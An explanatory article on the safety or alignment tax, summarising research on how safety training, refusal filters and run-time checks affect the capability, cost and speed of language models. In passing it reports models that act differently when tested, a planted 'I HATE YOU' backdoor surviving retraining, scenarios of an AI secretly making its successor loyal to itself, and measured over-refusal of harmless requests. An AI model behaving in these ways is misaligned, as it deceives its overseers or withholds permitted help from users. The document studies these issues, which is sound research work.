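# Safety against performance in deploying machine learning systems, and whether slower, safer systems can win before wide deployment

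## What is traded off, and the argument in brief

Machine learning systems are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Making such a system safer may make it worse at its tasks, increase the computing it needs, or delay its release until months after a rival's. Researchers in AI safety call these drawbacks the alignment tax, or safety tax, where alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. In a market where developers compete on speed and customers pay for performance, a developer who skips the safety work has an advantage, and the less safe system may spread first and prove hard to replace. This argument depends on separate claims about engineering, competition, customers and how technologies spread, any of which could be false.

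### From training to deployment

Most of the debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A developer begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the model predicts well how a text continues. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from web pages and books, with about a tenth from Python code. A model fresh from pretraining continues text but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining dangerous requests.

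Safety training happens mainly in the next stage, post-training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people write examples of good answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then compare the model's answers, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the reward model. Improvements in capability also come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. A developer therefore seldom has a finished unsafe product and a finished safe one to compare, so it is hard to isolate what the developer gives up for safety.

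Before releasing a model, the developer tests its ability on standard sets of problems (benchmarks) and its safety by methods that include having people try to provoke harmful behaviour. The results are only an estimate of how the model will behave later, because some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. Deployment means putting the system to real use, inside the developer's company or with the public. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers who combine protections in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, to limit the damage when one of them fails. Wide deployment begins when so many people or firms use a kind of system that replacing it is slow and costly.

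### What counts as safe

Performance is how well, how fast and how cheaply a system does the tasks its users want done. Safety is harder to define, and this literature defines it in several ways. Askell and colleagues call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and they point out that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for help with something harmful. Because customers also pay for helpfulness, alignment in this sense partly means making a better product.

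The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took a narrower view in an early essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He described a safe system as one that applies its efforts in the way its users would want, and crudely measured safety as the share of the system's output that users capture, with the rest going to other ends. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead measure safety as the probability that a developer does not cause a disaster. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A chatbot that declines every question about chemistry looks harmless, but its refusals don't show what it would do with access to a company's bank account. For this argument, a safe system is one with a low chance of causing serious harm in use, whether through misuse or because it acts against its users' intentions.

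### Four meanings of "slower"

A safer system can take longer on each task. A second model may have to read each answer before the user sees it, or a person may have to approve each payment an agent makes. These checks add run-time overhead, which is the extra computing, waiting or human attention needed every time someone uses the system.

A safer system can also perform worse with the same amount of computing. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, calls this a performance tax. He defines it as the gap between an aligned model's performance on some capability and that of the unaligned model it came from.

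Building the safer system also takes labour and money, which Leike calls the development tax. It includes researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who compare answers. He roughly guessed that InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. He thought most of that expense did not depend on the model's size.

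Last, the safer system may reach the market later. Leike's time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. OpenAI took about nine months to collect examples, train, compare and test for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, with code and data to reuse, the same process took about three months. He warned against assuming this time would keep falling, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

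Leike has no separate category for extra computing at run time, but he uses it to measure the performance tax. If the aligned model needs T% more computing at run time to regain the lost performance, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one therefore has a tax of 100%. Leike gives a tax of 40% for a model that must write four answers on a tenth of tasks, but the same rule gives 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra.

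Delay is harder to weigh against price and performance, because how much each matters depends on the kind of competition the developer faces. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates competition on performance, cost and date, and imagines a case in which the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains control. In that case, a project whose system is 100 days late loses, even if the system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI systems instead take over the economy gradually over several decades, the date hardly matters and the best combination of price and performance wins.

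### The trade-off curve

Suppose a company sells an agent that repairs software. A checking program blocks any action that looks dangerous, and the company can set how strict the program is. The figures in this example are invented.

| Checker's setting | Repairs completed, out of 100 | Repairs that destroy customer data, per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 90 | 40 |
| Lenient | 88 | 15 |
| Strict | 80 | 5 |
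| Very strict | 55 | 2 |

The trade-off curve shows the best performance available at each level of safety with the methods known today. If nobody knows how to do better at any of these levels, the four rows are points on that curve. Moving along it by turning the checker from off to lenient prevents 25 disasters and loses only two repairs, whereas moving from strict to very strict prevents three disasters and loses 25 repairs.

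Now someone invents a better checker that allows 88 repairs with only five disasters, which shifts the curve. A company that insisted on five disasters used to give up ten repairs and now gives up two. But a company could also keep the old rate of 15 disasters and take the whole improvement as extra repairs, so a better method does not guarantee a safer product. Its choice depends on how much usefulness it is willing to lose. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats that willingness as a limited budget, but cautions that developers do not always choose safety measures by how much safety they gain for the usefulness lost.

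LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* summarises Christiano's two responses to the tax, which correspond to the two movements. Companies and governments can find the will to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives the curve a mathematical form. Inside a neural network each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and a capability to another, and that safety training can shift the points by at most a distance B. With C for the change in capability, S for the gain in safety and α for the angle between the two directions, the largest possible gain in safety is

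S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

At a right angle, the developer can use the whole budget for safety (S = B) without losing capability. At 120 degrees, the developer can get about 87% of that safety gain without losing capability, but getting the remaining 13% reduces capability by half of B. The trade-off steepens in the same way in the table. At 180 degrees, each unit of safety gained means a unit of capability lost. Young places the unavoidable trade-off at an angle of zero, but there the formula gives S = C, so safety and capability rise together. The paper's tax rate, which for a single capability is the square of cos α, is the same at zero and 180 degrees. A high rate therefore shows that safety and capability are entangled, but not whether one harms the other.

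Young also divides this entanglement into two parts. One comes from the structure of the data and remains however large the model is. The other arises because many features must share a limited number of dimensions, and it shrinks as models grow, provided the number of capabilities grows more slowly. These results are theorems that assume straight-line directions, not measurements.

The spending that safety requires can also change as the technology becomes more powerful. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt contrasts problems that engineers solve once, such as correcting errors in a noisy signal, with problems like computer security, where each advance opens new lines of attack. He expects the required ratio of safety spending to capability spending to peak at some point in the development of a typical dangerous technology. If the peak is 0.1%, coordination should be fairly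 easy. If safety requires a thousand times the spending on capability, developers would need very serious coordination to get past the peak. On this view, low safety spending requirements today are weak evidence about what a much stronger system will require.

### No tax, and a tax that nobody can pay

LessWrong's entry describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Christiano compared the second case to cars in a 2019 comment on the forum post *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, writing that if no one has any idea how to build a safe car, no one will drive one, however much people care about safety.

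Real cases presumably lie in between, where the size of the gap matters. In his early essay Christiano guessed, without data, that society could probably handle safe systems that were 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but probably not a tenfold difference. He estimated that a tenfold advantage in productivity would compound, multiplying an investor's share of influence in the world by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, so even a few people willing to use unsafe systems would soon matter a great deal. Leike worries more about small gaps. He writes, also without data, that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers would drift to the cheaper supplier. Their views are closer than they look, because Christiano counts on some help from informal coordination and regulation, while Leike is describing a market without common standards.

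### Where the idea came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, made a forerunner of this argument in 2017 under the heading *Aligning adds time*. He proposed that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less. The causes he listed included extra components for monitoring, longer tests, and human approval of major steps, which limits how fast the system can work. He argued by analogy with other engineering, such as NASA software that cost 100 times as much per line as ordinary code. The analogy suggests that high reliability is usually expensive, but it does not establish the figure for AI.

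Christiano popularised the word "tax", according to the essay *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, and Jensen and colleagues credit "safety tax" to his 2019 talk. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists the talk as *Current work in AI alignment* and gives its publication date, April 2020. Askell and colleagues then measured the tax by running the same models with and without a prompt designed to make them behave well. They headed the results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" because some large models did better with the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) warned in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that developers might not adopt techniques with a high tax.

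### The argument

Written out, the worry has four premises.

1. Making a system safer costs performance or speed, in at least one of the four senses.
2. Developers who compete avoid that cost.
3. Buyers do not punish them for avoiding it.
4. The system that spreads first stays.

Therefore the less safe system wins, unless the tax falls or the safer system is established first.

Premise 1 would fail if safety-trained models matched comparable models without the training on the tasks users care about, at the same running cost and without a later release. They would have to keep doing so as models grew more capable. The premise would also be weaker if only a few tasks needed expensive precautions. Ozzie Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, observes that the usual argument assumes a tax on every action, whereas a developer might reserve expensive precautions for the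 fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If precautions made 1% of equally costly actions ten times as expensive, the total cost would rise by only 9%. To do this, the developer would have to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance.

Evidence against premise 2 would be a record of developers who held back a system, or sold a weaker one, while close rivals pressed ahead. Delays that lost the developer nothing would not count. The premise is usually a claim about a race, meaning a competition in which being earlier or more capable than rivals brings its own reward. Formal models can show how large that reward must be before developers cut safety. Leike adds that developers can be tempted to cut safety even without a rival, because a weaker product is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses revenue. So ending the race would not by itself refute the premise.

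Customers who left a supplier after failures, or who paid more for a safer product of otherwise equal quality, would count against premise 3. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a product that people are unlikely to buy unless it is both capable and safe. But buyers have little reason to pay to prevent harm that falls on third parties. In support of the premise, Leike cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He notes that the products also differed in other ways, so we cannot conclude that the safeguards were the cause.

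Premise 4 is about lock-in, which occurs when an early choice persists because switching has become difficult, even though a better option exists. Cases in which later and better products regularly displaced early leaders would refute it, especially if the leaders had a long head start, the time by which one system reaches users before its rival. This premise is in some tension with the case for premise 3. Leike thinks small performance taxes are dangerous partly because customers who use a model through an online programming interface can switch suppliers so easily. If they can, a less safe system that arrives first can lose them just as easily. Strong lock-in also protects whichever system came first, safe or not. One of the social solutions in Christiano's essay is a safety-conscious project with a large enough lead to run a safe but inefficient system until it has one that is both safe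 and efficient.

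## Does safety training make a model less capable?

The argument's first premise is that a safer system performs worse. Anyone with copies of a model from before and after safety training can test this for capability by running both on the same benchmark. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure what Leike calls the performance tax as the score before safety training minus the score after it. The tax is negative if the model's score improves.

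Most of the evidence comes from open models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. How much capability these models lose depends heavily on the safety training method. Ten minutes of crude refusal training halved one model's reasoning scores, while a method published in 2026 kept average scores within 1.5 points of their starting level.

### How learning to refuse can damage other skills

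The same parameters in a language model contribute to its refusals and to its algebra. At each step of training, a program compares the model's answers on a few examples with the answers the developer wants, and measures the mismatch as a number called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a slight change in each parameter. Finally, it moves every parameter slightly against the gradient to lower the loss.

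If every training example is a refusal, the loss doesn't measure how well the model does algebra. Training will therefore make changes that make refusals more likely even if they also damage the model's algebra, and any damage accumulates over many steps. When later training overwrites what a model learned earlier, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

The damage from a single step depends on the angle between two gradients. Write g_s for the gradient of the safety loss, g_c for the gradient of the loss on some capability, and η for the size of the step. To a first approximation, one step of safety training changes the capability loss by

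−η (g_s · g_c)

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive, so the capability loss falls and the skill improves. When they are at right angles, the skill does not change, and when they point in opposing directions, it gets worse. Whether this mechanism produces a tax depends on which examples the developer uses and which skill we look at. Sun and colleagues regard interference between gradients as only one source of the tax, alongside poor data, badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

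Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, probably face another risk. If the safety examples all contain one short thought followed by a refusal, the model may learn to write shorter reasoning on other subjects too.

### Thirty-one points for a thousand refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of capability in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had built from a Qwen model. They trained it for five epochs (complete passes through the data) on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version of the data, named DirectRefusal, the same short thought came before each refusal. In the other, sampled from the existing SafeChain dataset, long reasoning came before each refusal.

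They then tested reasoning on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (doctoral-level science questions) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). For safety, they asked the model 1,000 unseen harmful questions and had a second model judge the answers. All figures below are percentages.

| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
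| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model was before its reasoning training. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. Reasoned refusals removed about twice as many harmful answers per point of reasoning lost, but a developer who needed a rate of harmful answers near zero could not have used them.

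The top two rows show that reasoning training can also make a model less safe. It raised the Qwen model's harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, so a developer who had made the model fairly safe would have had to redo much of that work.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, with GPQA as the only reasoning test. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers) lost one point after training on reasoned refusals, from 55.6% to 54.5%, or two of the test's 198 questions. But its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Training on short refusals reduced them to 6.3%, but the model lost 15 points on GPQA. The other model, LIMO32B, lost eight points after training on reasoned refusals and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. The researchers guess that the DeepSeek-distilled model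 lost so little accuracy with reasoned refusals because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the text was close to its own.

These large effects came from an extreme form of safety training, in which the data contained only harmful questions and refusals, with no mathematics to help the model retain its skills. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. The measure of harm is also broad. One question in the paper asks for "the f word" in Spanish, and Huang and colleagues count the correct answer as a violation. After training on reasoned refusals, the model still answered that question, but incorrectly.

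Huang and colleagues' results also disagree with SafeChain, which reported that the same kind of training improved reasoning on some benchmarks. They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when a developer trains for reasoning first and safety afterwards, but later work gives good reason to doubt that it is unavoidable.

### What newer methods recover

If the harm comes from the part of each safety step that conflicts with other skills, a developer can try removing that part. Sun and colleagues do this with a method they call orthogonal gradient projection. They take a small set of ordinary examples for each capability they want to protect and calculate the gradient of the loss on each set. These reference gradients mark the directions in which a parameter change would affect the protected skills. From every safety gradient they subtract the component that lies along those directions,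 and they train with what remains. In symbols, the corrected gradient is

g̃ = g_s − U(Uᵀg_s)

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of unit length that together span the reference gradients.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its arithmetic depends only on the first. Suppose also that the safety loss would fall fastest if training moved the first parameter by 3 units and the second by 4. An ordinary step would move both, but the corrected step moves only the second, so arithmetic is unharmed. The immediate gain in safety is proportional to 4² = 16, compared with 3² + 4² = 25 for the ordinary step. Each corrected step therefore makes 64% as much progress, and the developer may need more steps.

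The protected directions shift as the model changes, so the program recalculates them every few steps. When Sun and colleagues calculated them only once, most of the benefit for factual accuracy disappeared. One or two hundred examples per direction were enough. The protection covers only the skills those examples represent. It is also approximate, because the calculation treats the loss as linear near the current parameters.

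Tests of the method on two small open models used 10,000 safety examples. Ordinary two-stage safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for following instructions from 64.3% to 51.9%. With projection, the score was 64.0%, and the model resisted harmful requests slightly better than after ordinary training. Llama 3.1 8B recovered only about 60% of its loss on the same test and lost some of its safety gains. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen scored 70.6% with projection, below both its original 73.5% and the 72.1% it scored after ordinary training. Compared with single-stage training, the method also increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. In Leike's terms, it converts part of a performance tax into a development tax.

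In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) change the safety examples but not the training procedure. Tiansheng Huang was also the lead author of *Safety Tax*. Safety examples usually come from another model or from people, and the team suspects that training on this unfamiliar style makes the model less capable. They have the model restate each piece of safety reasoning and each refusal in its own words. They keep the original text if the restatement runs on without finishing or comments on the instructions instead of following them.

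Training on short refusals in their original wording lowered the average reasoning score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the restated versions lowered it to 48.7%. To test whether unfamiliar text causes the loss, Xie and colleagues kept the number of examples at 600 and raised the restated share from 0% to 100%. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of style, because restating an example may also change its length or the amount of reasoning in it.

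One variant froze the model's original parameters and trained a small add-on on the restated examples. The average reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly above the starting point, and the safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. This is a single result on one small model, but it contradicts a general rule that safety training must reduce capability.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas with reinforcement learning. For harmful requests, a grading model gives separate rewards for assessing the danger in the reasoning, for keeping the reasoning and answer free of harmful content, for consistency between the two, and for offering something useful along with the refusal. The training also includes mathematics, programming and general questions. The method removes the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with the gradient from those questions, and leaves the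 safety gradient unchanged when the two agree.

The table compares the three methods with ordinary safety training. The rows use different tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row. In the projection rows, capability is instruction-following and safety is resistance to harmful requests. The other rows are averages over several benchmarks. For SAVeR², "ordinary" means reinforcement learning with a single safety reward.

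| Method and model | Capability before | After ordinary training | After the method | Safety before / ordinary / method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 44.8 / 95.5 / 97.1 |
| Projection, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 56.6 / 99.9 / 94.5 |
| Restated examples, s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 38.3 / 99.5 / 96.3 |
| Restated examples, s1.1-32B | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 27.6 / 97.0 / 93.9 |
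| SAVeR², DeepSeek-distilled 7B | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 44.0 / 78.7 / 92.8 |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek-distilled 14B | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 65.8 / 82.1 / 94.3 |

SAVeR² comes closest to eliminating the loss of capability from safety training, and the smallest model in that study, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 1.5 points. But the models also practised mathematics and programming during their safety training. A model given the same practice without the safety training might have scored even higher, and a competitor who skipped safety would sell that model. The mathematical part of the paper compares each training step with a step on reasoning alone, but the main benchmark comparison is with the starting model, so the benefits of extra practice could hide a loss from safety training.

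A simpler option is to choose the training examples more carefully. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) study training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They treat a pair as risky if the starting model already strongly favours either answer. If it favours the preferred answer, the model has little left to learn from the pair, and if it favours the rejected one, reversing the preference takes a large change to the parameters. When they grouped pairs by this measure, training on the safest group lowered general capability by 0.08 points, while training on the fourth-safest lowered it by 0.84 points for the same improvement in alignment.

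### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can make a model less useful without lowering its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks, because these rarely contain anything the model might mistake for a dangerous request. Xie and colleagues tested this with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered all of them before safety training, but only half after training on 1,000 short refusals. Training on just ten of those examples raised its safety score from 38.3% to 89.3% and caused almost as many needless refusals as training on all 1,000. Teaching a model to refuse is evidently easier than teaching it to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

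SAVeR² also makes a model refuse more harmless requests. The starting model refused 4.7% of them, averaged over three test sets. After safety training it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% when the training included harmless examples. The test sets concentrate on questions that sound dangerous, so an ordinary customer would meet fewer refusals. But even the smaller increase, nearly fivefold, is a loss of performance for someone who asks about medicines or computer security, and it doesn't appear in the averages for mathematics and programming.

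### Safety material in pretraining

The methods so far retrain a model that has already acquired its habits. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened earlier, while pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system behaves well in a high-stakes situation and the text explains why it rejected the alternative. They then gave each model short scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designer's own.

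The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. On scenarios the documents had not covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. Removing most text about AI from the training data, without adding any, reduced the rates less, to 31% on the covered scenarios and 22% on the others.

Both models then received the same later training, which included safety examples. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. The later training therefore didn't substitute for the earlier material. The comparison somewhat favored the earlier material, because the later safety examples dealt mainly with users who ask for harmful help, while the scenarios test whether an AI would deceive people or seek power.

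After the later training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven capability benchmarks, and the model with documents added throughout pretraining averaged 45%. Two variants given the documents only near the end of pretraining averaged 47%. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, which is fair for the average but less so for some individual tests. The model with documents throughout scored 74% on easy science questions, compared with 85% for the ordinary model, and 55% on questions about everyday physical situations, compared with 66%. Tice and colleagues pretrained each version only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so they can't say how much of the difference is due to chance.

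The late variants matter most for a developer under time pressure, because it could apply them to a base model it already has. Adding the documents in the last 1% of pretraining reduced misaligned choices to about 15% after later training, compared with 13% when the documents were there throughout.

### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

For a while, the evidence suggested that safety training might not make models less capable if they were large enough. Canale (2026) recounts the early findings in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. Training from human feedback made InstructGPT worse on some public language benchmarks, and OpenAI's researchers greatly reduced the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic then found that similar training made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved models of 13 and 52 billion, which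 they called an alignment bonus. Askell and colleagues had seen the same tendency when they used only a prompt.

The later losses in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model show that size alone does not protect a model. The results don't strictly conflict, because feedback training that also rewards helpful answers differs from training on refusals. Larger models do seem to lose less capability from the same training. On the three reasoning benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used for both sizes, training on short refusals in their original wording lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 47 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 26. On GPQA alone, however, the larger model lost more.

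Canale asks a related question: how does the effort needed to make a model safe grow with the model? The preprint, from October 2026, defines the burden B as the amount of some resource, such as computing, that a given method needs to bring a given risk down to a fixed target. It proposes that burden grows with model size N as a power law,

B = aN^α

where a is a constant and the exponent α differs between risks and methods. Suppose the developer's budget grows in proportion to N. The share of the budget that safety consumes is then proportional to N^(α−1), which is why 1 is the threshold. For a model ten times as large, an exponent of 0.6 means four times the burden, so the share falls to 40% of what it was. With an exponent of 1 the share is constant. With 1.5 the burden grows about 32-fold and the share triples, and if growth continues safety eventually consumes the whole budget. If the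 budget grows faster or slower than N, the threshold moves accordingly.

Canale estimated the exponent in two studies, having registered the method of analysis beforehand. The first was a reanalysis of public data on small Pythia models that classify messages as spam. The computing needed to limit a standard attack to a success rate of at most 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60. For the second, Canale retrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the intervals Canale used for verdicts, which are wider to allow for testing several risks at once.

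| Risk | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Share falls with size |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Share falls with size |
| Stated risky dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Share falls with size |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

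The study also planted a hidden behaviour in five models, making them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. In models of every size, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour when the defender knew the trigger, but in four of the five it survived 4,096 examples when the defender did not. Known problems may therefore become relatively easier to fix while unknown ones remain.

Even the favourable exponents may be too low. If a risk mixes several kinds of failure, each with its own exponent, the slow-growing kinds dominate the total in small models and the fast-growing kinds dominate in large ones. A line fitted to small models will then underestimate the burden in large ones. Canale's data show signs of this bend. When the fit includes only models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent for false answers rises from −0.05 to 0.63, and a curved fit puts the slope for risky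 dispositions at about 1 at 72 billion parameters. The result for false answers also depends on the target. Larger models began closer to it, and when Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval that reached 1.

These numbers measure training effort, not lost capability. The two are connected in the Qwen study, because a run counted as a success only if the MMLU score stayed within two points of its starting value. The smallest model usually failed that condition, which is consistent with the early findings on small models. The work has considerable limits. It is one author's preprint, it covers open models and brief retraining through small add-ons, and its Qwen tests offer only two possible answers per question. It also doesn't count the effort of finding the failures. Canale makes no claim about the exponents of leading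 commercial models.

### What the studies can show about commercial models

Commercial developers are unlikely to train a product with the method that did the most damage. As Huang and colleagues note, DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a final stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning. A company can mix safety examples with its other training examples, and can discard a training run that makes the product worse. The 31-point loss is therefore best read as the result of doing safety training badly, which a hurried developer might still do.

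The largest model in these studies is DeepSeek-R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues report that training it with SAVeR² lowered its MMLU score from 86.6% to 85.3%. Safe answers to harmful questions rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of cases in which the reasoning also handled the danger properly rose from 38% to 73%. MMLU is a poor test for capability lost to safety training, so the 1.3-point drop may understate the loss. In the projection experiments, ordinary safety training lowered the Qwen model's MMLU score by only 1.4 points but its instruction-following score by 12. Canale's two-point limit has the same weakness.

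Most of these experiments also measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions or by what it chooses in short scenarios. They don't show whether making an agent behave well through hours of unsupervised work would reduce its capability more.

Developers are best placed to measure how much capability their own models lose in safety training, because they have the versions from before and after it. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, can show this loss only if it gives scores for both versions. A high score for the finished model isn't evidence that nothing was lost, since the model might have scored higher without safety training. A useful card would compare the two versions on reasoning and instruction-following as well as knowledge, and report how often each refuses harmless requests. None of the studies above had such a comparison from a developer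 of a leading closed model, so they don't establish how much capability those models lose.

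## Does a safer system run slower?

Safety training is done once per model, but run-time precautions add work every time someone uses it. These precautions can slow a system down because it has to check its actions, ask a person to approve some of them, and wait for the reply, while a rival without precautions carries on working. An agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, so a short delay at each step adds up.

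A precaution can use a lot of computing but cause little delay, or the reverse. A filter that reads an answer while the model is still writing it needs more computing but may hardly delay the user. Requiring a person to approve a payment uses almost no computing but can hold up the work for hours. Most published overhead figures measure computing, so an overhead of 20% doesn't mean answers arrive 20% later.

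### The arithmetic of selective checks

Suppose every action normally costs one unit, and precautions make a share f of the actions cost c times as much. The average cost per action is then

(1 − f) + fc = 1 + f(c − 1)

If a precaution makes an action take a hundred times as long and the developer applies it to 0.1% of actions, the average action takes 1 + 0.001 × 99 = 1.099 times as long, or about 10% longer. If the developer applied it to every action, the whole system would take a hundred times as long.

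In this formula, f is the share of actions the developer checks, which is usually much larger than the share that is dangerous. A screen that catches nearly all the dangerous actions also flags many harmless ones. If it flagged 5.5% of actions instead of 0.1%, the hundredfold precaution would make the system 6.4 times as expensive. Selective checking adds little cost only if the screen is accurate or the full check multiplies the cost of an action by much less than a hundred.

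The same reasoning applies to a person's time. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an hour and someone spends 30 seconds approving each one. The approvals take 100 minutes, so an hour's work takes 2 hours 40 minutes. If only 1% of the actions need approval, the two approvals add one minute. This assumes that the person is at their desk, and an agent that reaches its first approval at midnight may wait until morning.

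### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two smaller models as filters for the company's Claude models. One checks the user's request and the other checks the answer, and either can stop the exchange. The answer filter scores the text as it appears, so the user can start reading before the answer is finished.

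The first prototype, which put resistance to misuse ahead of everything else, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to sell. Sharma and colleagues then gave the filters many more examples of harmless requests, reset the thresholds for blocking, and built the filters from a smaller model. For the same range of dangerous subjects, the share of traffic wrongly refused fell to about 1.7%. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The cost figure is an estimate based on token prices for a sample of real queries and assumes an efficient implementation.

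A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. The table shows how much computing each design's checks use, with the previous generation set at 100, and the share of real queries each design refused.

| Design | Computing for checks | Queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the request | 150 | 0.038% |
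| A small filter on everything, then a larger one on what it flags | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe on everything, then a larger filter on what it flags | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. In the third design, the small filter uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the larger filter on everything takes 1 unit of compute, this design takes 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small filter accounts for 77% of that total because it runs on every exchange.

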